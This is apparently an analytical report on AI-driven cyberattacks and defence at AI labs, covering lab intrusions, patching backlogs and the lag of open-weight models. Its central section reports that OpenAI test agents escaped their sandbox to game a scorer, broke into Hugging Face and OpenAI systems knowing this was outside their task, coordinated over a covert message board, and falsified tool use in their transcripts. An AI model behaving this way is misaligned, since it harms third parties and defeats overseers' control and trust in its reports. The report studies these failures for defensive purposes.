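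The attacker then used similar methods against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting the attack slightly for each. The attacker wanted access to a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says that the attacker tried more than a dozen routes, that all of them failed, and that its own systems were never compromised. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that attacks on it failed, but the account also includes a successful attack on a supplier, which is less flattering to the industry.

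The failure is weak evidence that labs are safe. Suppose the attacker tried twelve independent routes, each with a 22 percent chance of success. All twelve would still fail about 5 percent of the time, so the result can't rule out a fairly high chance per route. If the routes shared an obstacle, twelve failures would be even weaker evidence. The attacker was also a criminal on a short campaign, while the pessimists worry mostly about states that can spend years on one target. Earlier access to Mythos Preview through data-labelling contractors had also shown that a route through a supplier could work.

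None of the cases Anthropic describes involves an outsider using AI to steal a leading lab's weights. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was different because OpenAI's own agents carried it out, and no outside attacker directed them.

The lack of a known theft is also weak evidence that none has happened, because state operations rarely become public and a state can use models that no lab monitors. If only 5 percent of successful state thefts came to light, there would be an 86 percent chance (0.95³) of hearing about none of three thefts. Someone who began by thinking three thefts and no thefts equally likely would become only 54 percent confident that there had been none. The 5 percent is an assumption, but it is consistent with what RAND's experts said.

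### Observations that would move each side

The pessimists should lower their estimate of the danger if a security team using the same model as the attacker stopped nearly every attack on a realistic range, and if that result held for the next two or three generations of models. A single good result could soon be out of date, because the success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100 percent between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

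Optimists should worry much more if a model started outside a network like a lab's, reached a large dummy file standing in for the weights, and copied it out despite an egress limit while a competent team watched. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in Zero Energy and to test starting positions outside and inside the network. Those changes would help show whether a model can get in, but a test would also need a live team and a large file to steal.

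Labs could learn more by running such attacks on their own systems. In a simpler exercise, AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a test version of its research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. A lab's results would settle little unless it published how many attacks it ran, how far each got and how long its defenders took to notice.

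## What happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, it had a security team, which used AI to notice the break-in and work out what had happened. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, so the incident is evidence about attack and defence at two AI companies.

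OpenAI published the fullest account of the attack in a technical report in August, and the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how far the agents got and how well the safeguards worked, so the evidence on both comes from the two companies themselves.

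### From a test to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards. The two models that took part in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some tasks may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation, but they began leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. They got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service.

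Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and together sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. The reasoning also shows that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

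The table combines the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet | OpenAI did not detect it at the time |
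| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed | No known response |
| 11–12 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and gained administrator access | Hugging Face's security tools raised signals |
| 13 July | Downloaded private source code | Hugging Face cut off the intruder |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
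| 19 July | Gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines | OpenAI received an alert and stopped the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and disclosed its role |

The attack on Hugging Face moved fastest on 11 July. The agents got from their first command on a single production system to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, starting with the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's findings by the technology company noze, puts 44 percent of these actions on 11 July.

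### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed an edit to its code, but the edit never became part of Hugging Face's product.

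The agents did much less damage to customers than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. The company found no changes to public models, datasets or software packages, and noze reports that network records rule out bulk copying of the internal database the agents had read.

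Agents gained their most serious access at OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. That day, agents also took control of a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud. They read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials), including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also changed network settings, which may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet.

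OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products. Its report describes no access to model weights, although the company locked down the weights of the research model's family afterwards. This much access to a lab's cloud would be a serious concern even if the agents never looked for the weights, because they had completed several of the steps needed to steal them.

### How Hugging Face used AI to respond

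According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data. Connections between several of these signals revealed the break-in. This is close to Shlegeris's proposal to have AI investigate every alert.

However, the warning came late. Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week", so the detection probably happened on Monday 13 July. By then the agents had been reading data from production systems for about two days. noze reports that several security tools had raised signals during the attack, but the company hadn't given them high enough priority or connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have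 contributed to the delay.

It is also unclear how much the response limited the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine. Those included the runs of every agent they had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. The remaining agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The company cut off the remaining agents, but the attack it faced on Monday was much weaker than it had been on Saturday.

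AI was more clearly useful in the investigation. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from a machine those agents were using as a base. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. At one minute per event, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read 17,600 events.

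### Why the commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own hardware, so it didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company. GLM-5.2 decoded most of the commands and data that the agents had disguised, and helped build a tool for exploring the record of the attack. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had recovered only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team found after decoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only those, the intruder could still have used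 the rest.

The refusals hindered the investigation, but they didn't cause the break-in, because Hugging Face began the analysis after detecting the agents. Still, the defenders had to work around safeguards, while the attackers ran without them. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it doesn't argue against safeguards on commercial models.

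A leading lab can solve this problem more easily because it can run its own models with fewer restrictions. The problem matters more for the lab's suppliers, which may have neither an unrestricted model nor the hardware to run one. Providers can also make exceptions to their restrictions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

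### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's security tools also raised alerts, including two before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, another team of responders discovered that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

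In these cases, OpenAI failed to act on information it already had, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. Better detection alone wouldn't have helped if the people who received the alert had still let the test continue.

If responders had stopped the tests within half an hour of the alert on 19 July, they could have prevented agents from reading the 956 secrets. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's timeline puts the reading of the secrets at 14:43. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents also gained full control of a cloud machine. Hugging Face had noticed an unknown intruder about a week before OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own agents.

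OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence than catching a new attack would be. This kind of monitoring also works only on models the lab runs. An outside attacker's agents would reason on the attacker's computers, so the lab would see only their actions.

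The agents' records weren't entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts contained at least some falsified tool use, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. The examples they found were small tests, and the agents apparently aimed to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they couldn't rule out more sophisticated cases they had missed. A lab that relies on AI to review what agents do therefore needs records that those agents can't change.

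### Would basic precautions have been enough?

Saxe criticised the apparent lack of monitoring during the tests and thinks known basic practices would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's later report supports much of his criticism. If OpenAI had paused the test on 27 June until it understood what the agents were doing, the July attack probably wouldn't have happened.

Ordinary mistakes at Hugging Face also helped the agents. A configuration error had given a shared account administrator rights over several groups of machines. The agents also found a key for creating valid login tokens and another for joining the company's private network. noze concludes that the intrusion succeeded mainly because accounts and credentials were badly managed, even though the agents also used previously unknown flaws.

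Fixing known flaws would not have been enough, though. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, agents took only about two days to reach the internet again, through a flaw the repairs hadn't covered. Saxe's argument is strongest for practices that work even against unknown flaws, such as watching the agents, stopping a suspicious test and limiting what each account can reach.

OpenAI puts more weight on how capable the models had become, which Brockman admitted the company had underestimated. The technical report says more mildly that OpenAI had designed its controls around its "understanding of the threat at the time". That underestimate explains why OpenAI had isolated the agents so weakly, but it is a less convincing excuse for resuming the tests after agents had already taken over an internal service.

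Others stress the agents' speed and persistence. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) notes that Hugging Face's team acknowledges a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. But the agents could test more routes than a human could, and they replaced failed ones faster. They also shared what they learned. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to build on the discovery.

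With this many agents, one can be likely to break in even if each has only a small chance. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5 percent chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 97 percent, and that agent could tell the others. Real agents would often try the same ideas, so the true chance would be lower, but a company could no longer count on an obscure mistake going unnoticed.

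This makes Saxe's precautions more important but also harder to carry out, because an attacker may need only a few exceptions to them. It supports the pessimists if labs keep making such exceptions, and the optimists if AI can find and remove them before attackers use them.

### How this differs from a theft of weights

The agents began inside OpenAI's research environment, with computers and tools the company had given them, so the incident was more like an attack by an insider than a break-in from outside. They also had no safeguards to get past, and the research model that did most of the damage was never available to the public. An outside group would need a similarly capable model and have to pay for the computing power to run hundreds of agents for days.

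The agents weren't looking for weights either. The largest file OpenAI describes them taking from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes. A two-terabyte model would be about 2,700 times that size, so copying it out would be much more likely to hit an egress limit. So the incident gives little evidence about whether AI agents could get a lab's weights past the controls designed to protect them.

The agents disguised their commands and removed some traces, but they didn't try to stay hidden for months. They overloaded an important OpenAI service and made thousands of attempts in a few days. An intelligence agency might act much more slowly and avoid anything likely to raise an alert. Hugging Face detected a large, hurried attack, but that doesn't show that it would notice a slow, careful one. OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise even this attack as its own.

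Identifying the attacker could also be harder. Even with its AI analysis, Hugging Face couldn't tell on 16 July which model had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) expects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A foreign government that carried out such an attack deliberately would be unlikely to tell the victim it was responsible.

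## Whether flaws are fixed as fast as AI finds them

OpenAI fixed its package service in July, but the fix held its agents back for only about two days. Forecasts that AI will end up favouring defenders assume that people install fixes before attackers can use the flaws. By late 2026, AI had made flaws much easier to find. It had also sped up fixes, but by less, and mostly at companies that fix their own code.

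### One flaw in curl

The developers of the download tool curl publish almost everything about how they handle flaws, which makes it a good example for studying how a flaw gets fixed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. During some uploads, curl kept using memory it had already released. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use this to run its own code on the user's computer, though Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely just crash curl.

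Tong reported the flaw on 15 September with a reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault on demand. The curl team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg says that writing reproducers used to be really complicated for reporters and now takes "a prompt or two". AI therefore sped up both the discovery and the confirmation, and gave the team a better report.

The release took much longer. The team cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six but didn't want to rush and make new mistakes. It published the repaired version on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Attackers could then study the repair and build an exploit against anyone who hadn't installed it.

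A month per release may be tolerable when serious flaws are rare, and in curl they seem to be. Someone scanned the code with Mythos Preview that spring, and the model reported five vulnerabilities, of which the curl team confirmed one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing. But the first scan missed the September flaw if it was already in the code by then.

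On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent the team 45 more reports at once. The team accepted five of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, and three described no real problem. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. Some of the AI's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

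Optimists could take this as a sign that a heavily searched program eventually runs short of serious flaws, but the people who fix those flaws also have to handle minor reports. According to Stenberg, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 by November, and all the main developers felt overloaded. They had refused vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Since 26 October they have handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so more people can help, although Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

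### The Glasswing backlog

Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, its programme to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in one month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

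Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes a running count of what happens to them. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved some of the May figures. The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), include flaws found by its other models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
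| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of patches grew more than sixfold while the number of reports roughly tripled, so repair sped up. But over those five months, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. As early as May, some maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

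Flaws also wait before they reach the maintainers. By November, security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed only about one in six candidate flaws. They judged 94 percent of those to be real, but Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the confirmed ones. In August it offered $35 million in Claude credits to groups that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The credits don't pay for more maintainers, so they will help most if AI can take over checking and patching.

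The 12 percent figure probably makes repair look worse than it is. Many reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. The confirmed flaws also include some that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. On the other hand, the patch count includes every fix a project has released, even if nobody has installed it.

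Outsiders have questioned the data too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic later published more of those details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared Anthropic's summary figures with its list of individual flaws. The summary counted 421 patched flaws, but the list marked only 202 as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

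Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is good for users, because other people are finding and fixing some of the same flaws, but it also suggests that an attacker could find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. The exact share of patched flaws is uncertain because the records don't match, but the great majority have no known fix in either of Garrity's counts.

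### Companies that fix their own code

Companies have repaired their own software much faster than open-source projects have. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests repairs, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is mainly because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

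Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and applications, has described such a process in detail. It found that asking one AI agent to search a whole program worked badly, because the agent covered only a sliver of the code before running out of working memory. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes eight stages that divide up the work:

1. Agents map the program and the places where an attacker might get in.
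2. About fifty agents search at once, each for one kind of flaw in one area, and run test attacks.
3. A separate agent tries to disprove each discovery.
4. The system sends agents back to areas that they covered only thinly.
5. It merges reports that have the same cause.
6. Another agent checks whether an outsider's input can actually reach the flaw.
7. If it can, the system starts new searches in the other programs that use the faulty code.
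8. An agent writes a report in a standard format.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the company's agents had produced 20,799 possible flaws by June 2026, of which 12,057 survived attempts to disprove them. Cloudflare added flaws from another search tool, then removed duplicates, misdirected reports and low-risk flaws, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

The same post gives a typical timetable for a program of about 30,000 lines. The system takes roughly 14 hours to find and check about 80 flaws and draft a patch for each. The ten or so most urgent patches are running on Cloudflare's live systems within five days, and the others follow over 15 to 20 days. So even if AI did its part instantly, the urgent patches would arrive only about half a day sooner, because people have to review them and Cloudflare introduces them gradually to avoid breaking anything.

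Skipping those checks would be dangerous. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few patches fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare's system now tests each patch, and a person must approve it. Cloudflare says some security teams aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, but a team whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them.

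In August 2025, AI systems working without human help competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA. They found flaws planted in open-source programs and patched most of the ones they found. Prepared tests can settle whether a patch works in a contest, but a company also has to avoid breaking behaviour that customers depend on and no test covers, and it still has to get the patch onto every machine.

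### How much repair is enough

In the earlier illustration of how attackers might gain first and defenders later, defenders fixed every flaw they found. Suppose they fix only a share f of them in time, with the repair running on every affected machine before an attacker tries the flaw. If there are N flaws in total and each side finds a share p of them, attackers can then use N·p·(1−f·p) flaws instead of N·p·(1−p). The table gives the results for 100 flaws.

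| Share that each side finds | Usable if defenders fix 100% in time | Usable if they fix 70% | Usable if they fix 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 30.4 | 50 |

If both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws and defenders fix 70 percent in time, about 30 remain usable, more than three times as many as the 9 at the start. To get back down to 9, defenders would have to fix about 92 percent in time.

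The number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found a share 1/(2f) of all flaws. If f is 0.5, that share is 100 percent, so the attacker's position improves until both sides have found everything. If f is lower, the peak lies beyond 100 percent, so more discovery by both sides never helps the defender.

Defenders should still keep searching. If there are N flaws, attackers find a share a, defenders find a share d, and a share f of the flaws defenders find are fixed, then attackers can use N·a·(1−f·d) flaws. That number falls whenever defenders find more and attackers don't. The danger is that new models will help both sides find more flaws while repair stays slow.

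f can be low even when each step usually succeeds. Suppose maintainers learn of 80 percent of the flaws in time and patch 80 percent of those in time, and users install 80 percent of the patches in time. Then f is 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is barely above the point at which more discovery stops helping. Glasswing's 12 percent suggests that f for open-source software could easily be below one half, though it isn't an estimate of f, because it includes reports that maintainers have only just received and doesn't count installation.

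Defenders can also raise f without a patch. A barrier that keeps attackers from reaching a flaw works as well as a patch for as long as it holds. Cloudflare recommends such barriers, and also recommends dividing programs so that a break-in to one part doesn't give access to the others.

### What a lab can patch itself

For its own code, an AI lab is in much the same position as Cloudflare. It has the source, the models and staff who can install a patch on every machine, so it should be able to fix urgent flaws within days if its researchers tolerate the interruption.

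A lab has less control over code from elsewhere than over its own. The flaws Anthropic has published include some in the Linux kernel; in runc, which starts programs inside sealed-off "containers"; and in Firecracker, which keeps virtual machines apart on a shared server. Such software matters to a lab that has to isolate experimental agents from its other systems, as OpenAI failed to do in July.

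A lab that knows about a flaw in open-source software can repair its own copy without waiting for the official release. Anthropic has an unusual advantage because it knows about thousands of flaws that other users will learn of only later. It has also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. But a state or other intruder that stole its list of unpatched flaws would get a large supply of zero-days without having to search for them.

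A lab has fewer options when the flaw is in a cloud or chip supplier's product. A lab that rents its computers can't rewrite the cloud company's management software, and it usually can't change the software built into a chip. It can limit what reaches the faulty part, but it has to wait for the supplier to fix it. Installing the fix may then require taking machines out of a training run.

AI also adds flaws to the lab's own code. Cloudflare warns that a model allowed to patch freely may introduce dozens of new bugs. Checks before release can catch many of them, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many partners already use Mythos Preview for such checks. Still, a lab has far more code to check if its models write far more than its staff used to.

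Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's own code and its suppliers' code each contain 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find 90 percent of them. The lab fixes 95 percent of what it finds in its own code in time, but its suppliers fix only 50 percent. Attackers then have about 13 usable flaws in the lab's code and 50 in the suppliers'. If AI doubles the amount of code the lab writes, and the flaws double with it, the 13 become 26. If the suppliers start to fix 70 percent in time, their 50 become 33, which slightly more than offsets the flaws from the lab's extra code. A lab might therefore gain more by lending its models and engineers to suppliers than by perfecting its own repairs.

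### Measuring repair at a lab

A lab could measure f on its own systems. It would use each new model to search everything it runs, including suppliers' software where it has access. For each serious flaw, it would record when the model found it and when the last affected machine had either a repair or a barrier that stopped a test attack. Cloudflare says a single search finds only about half the flaws that repeated searches do, and that different models find different flaws, so the lab would need several searches with more than one model.

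The deadline should depend on when attackers could find the same flaws. One practical choice is the day anyone can download a model that finds them. Suppose a lab finds 200 serious flaws in January, and in July an open-weight model can find 150 of them. If the lab has dealt with 120 of those 150 everywhere by then, f is 120/150, or 0.8. This deadline would be too late if a state had an equally good model earlier, so the lab should also publish f for shorter periods, such as 30 and 90 days.

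The lab should report f separately for its own code and its suppliers' code, since an average could hide the weaker of the two. It should also count how many serious flaws an attacker could still use. If that number fell over several generations of models while f stayed above 0.9 for both kinds of code, that would be strong evidence for the optimists on this point. If f for suppliers' code stayed below one half while each new model found more flaws, the pessimists would be right to expect better models to make the lab easier to break into, however quickly it patched its own code.

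## How long defenders keep the better model

How long a lab has to fix a flaw depends on when attackers get a model that can find it. The lab can run its newest model on its own systems before anyone outside has it. Public estimates from 2026 put the hacking ability of the best open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind that of the best closed ones. That is enough time for a lab to patch a lot of its code but not to rebuild its network.

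### What ends the head start

The head start begins when the lab has a working model and ends when an attacker can use one that is just as good. Any of these events could end it:

- A rival lab releases an equally capable model, and attackers get round its safeguards.
- Someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities.
- A competitor copies the abilities by distillation.
- A criminal pays for the lab's own model and lies about the purpose.
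- A state trains a comparable model, perhaps in secret.
- Someone steals the weights.

Different attackers catch up with a lab at different times. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight developer matches it in September. Measured from release, as in published estimates, the lag is six months, but the lab has had eight months to use the model against criminals who rely on open weights. It had only four months against a foreign government that trained its own equivalent by May, and one month against a spy who took the weights in February.

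Few governments could train such a model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the leading systems. But a government that trains a model for espionage has no reason to announce it, so a lab's head start over China could be shorter than any public estimate.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, did this for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and for GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used in its investigation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), also assessed GLM-5.2. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch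 AI, lists results for Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks, and for its separate hacking index.

| Source | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
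| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI's figures suggest that open models are less far behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's suggest the opposite, though its two figures are five months apart and cover different models.

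AISI tested models on 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, but it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

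AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has since shortened. The gap in ability may not have shrunk, because by AISI's estimates the length of hacking task that the best models can complete went from doubling every 8 months to doubling every 4.7. At the slower rate, an 8-month lag means the closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the open model can (2^(8/8)). At the faster rate, a 5.5-month lag means tasks about 2.25 times as long (2^(5.5/4.7)). Defenders would have a slightly larger advantage than before, but for less time.

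These estimates also depend heavily on which models have been released. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Kimi K3 and later tests

AISI and CAISI looked for signs of such a jump in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by the end of the month. CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American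 models.

The difference was largest at the last step, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached that step in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The same test can give quite different lags, depending on the measure. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in results from April, and an open model first finished it about three months later. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, a model from February, so the lag in average steps is about five months. The average is a better guide to what an attacker can rely on, though the single success matters more to a defender facing someone who can try ten times.

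CAISI calls the assessment preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the attacks.

Tests from November show a smaller gap between open models and the frontier. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays reporting by WIRED. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, met about 81 percent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives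 and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists the closed models' makers as Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test included no Anthropic models. The models ran inside A Security's own system of four agents, which may have done some of the planning that strong models do better than weak ones.

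Flaws planted in web applications are a much easier target than Chrome, and a test that many models nearly pass can't show how far ahead the best one is. AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, is a better test. Help Net Security reports that two models have solved it, both from OpenAI. The date when an open-weight model first solves it reliably would show how long open-weight models take to catch up on the kind of attack that labs should fear most.

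### Who gets the restricted models

Labs try to lengthen the head start by giving their best hacking models only to organisations they have approved. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers of its Daybreak Red tier, and named Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies already using it. Everyone else gets models whose safeguards block much of this work.

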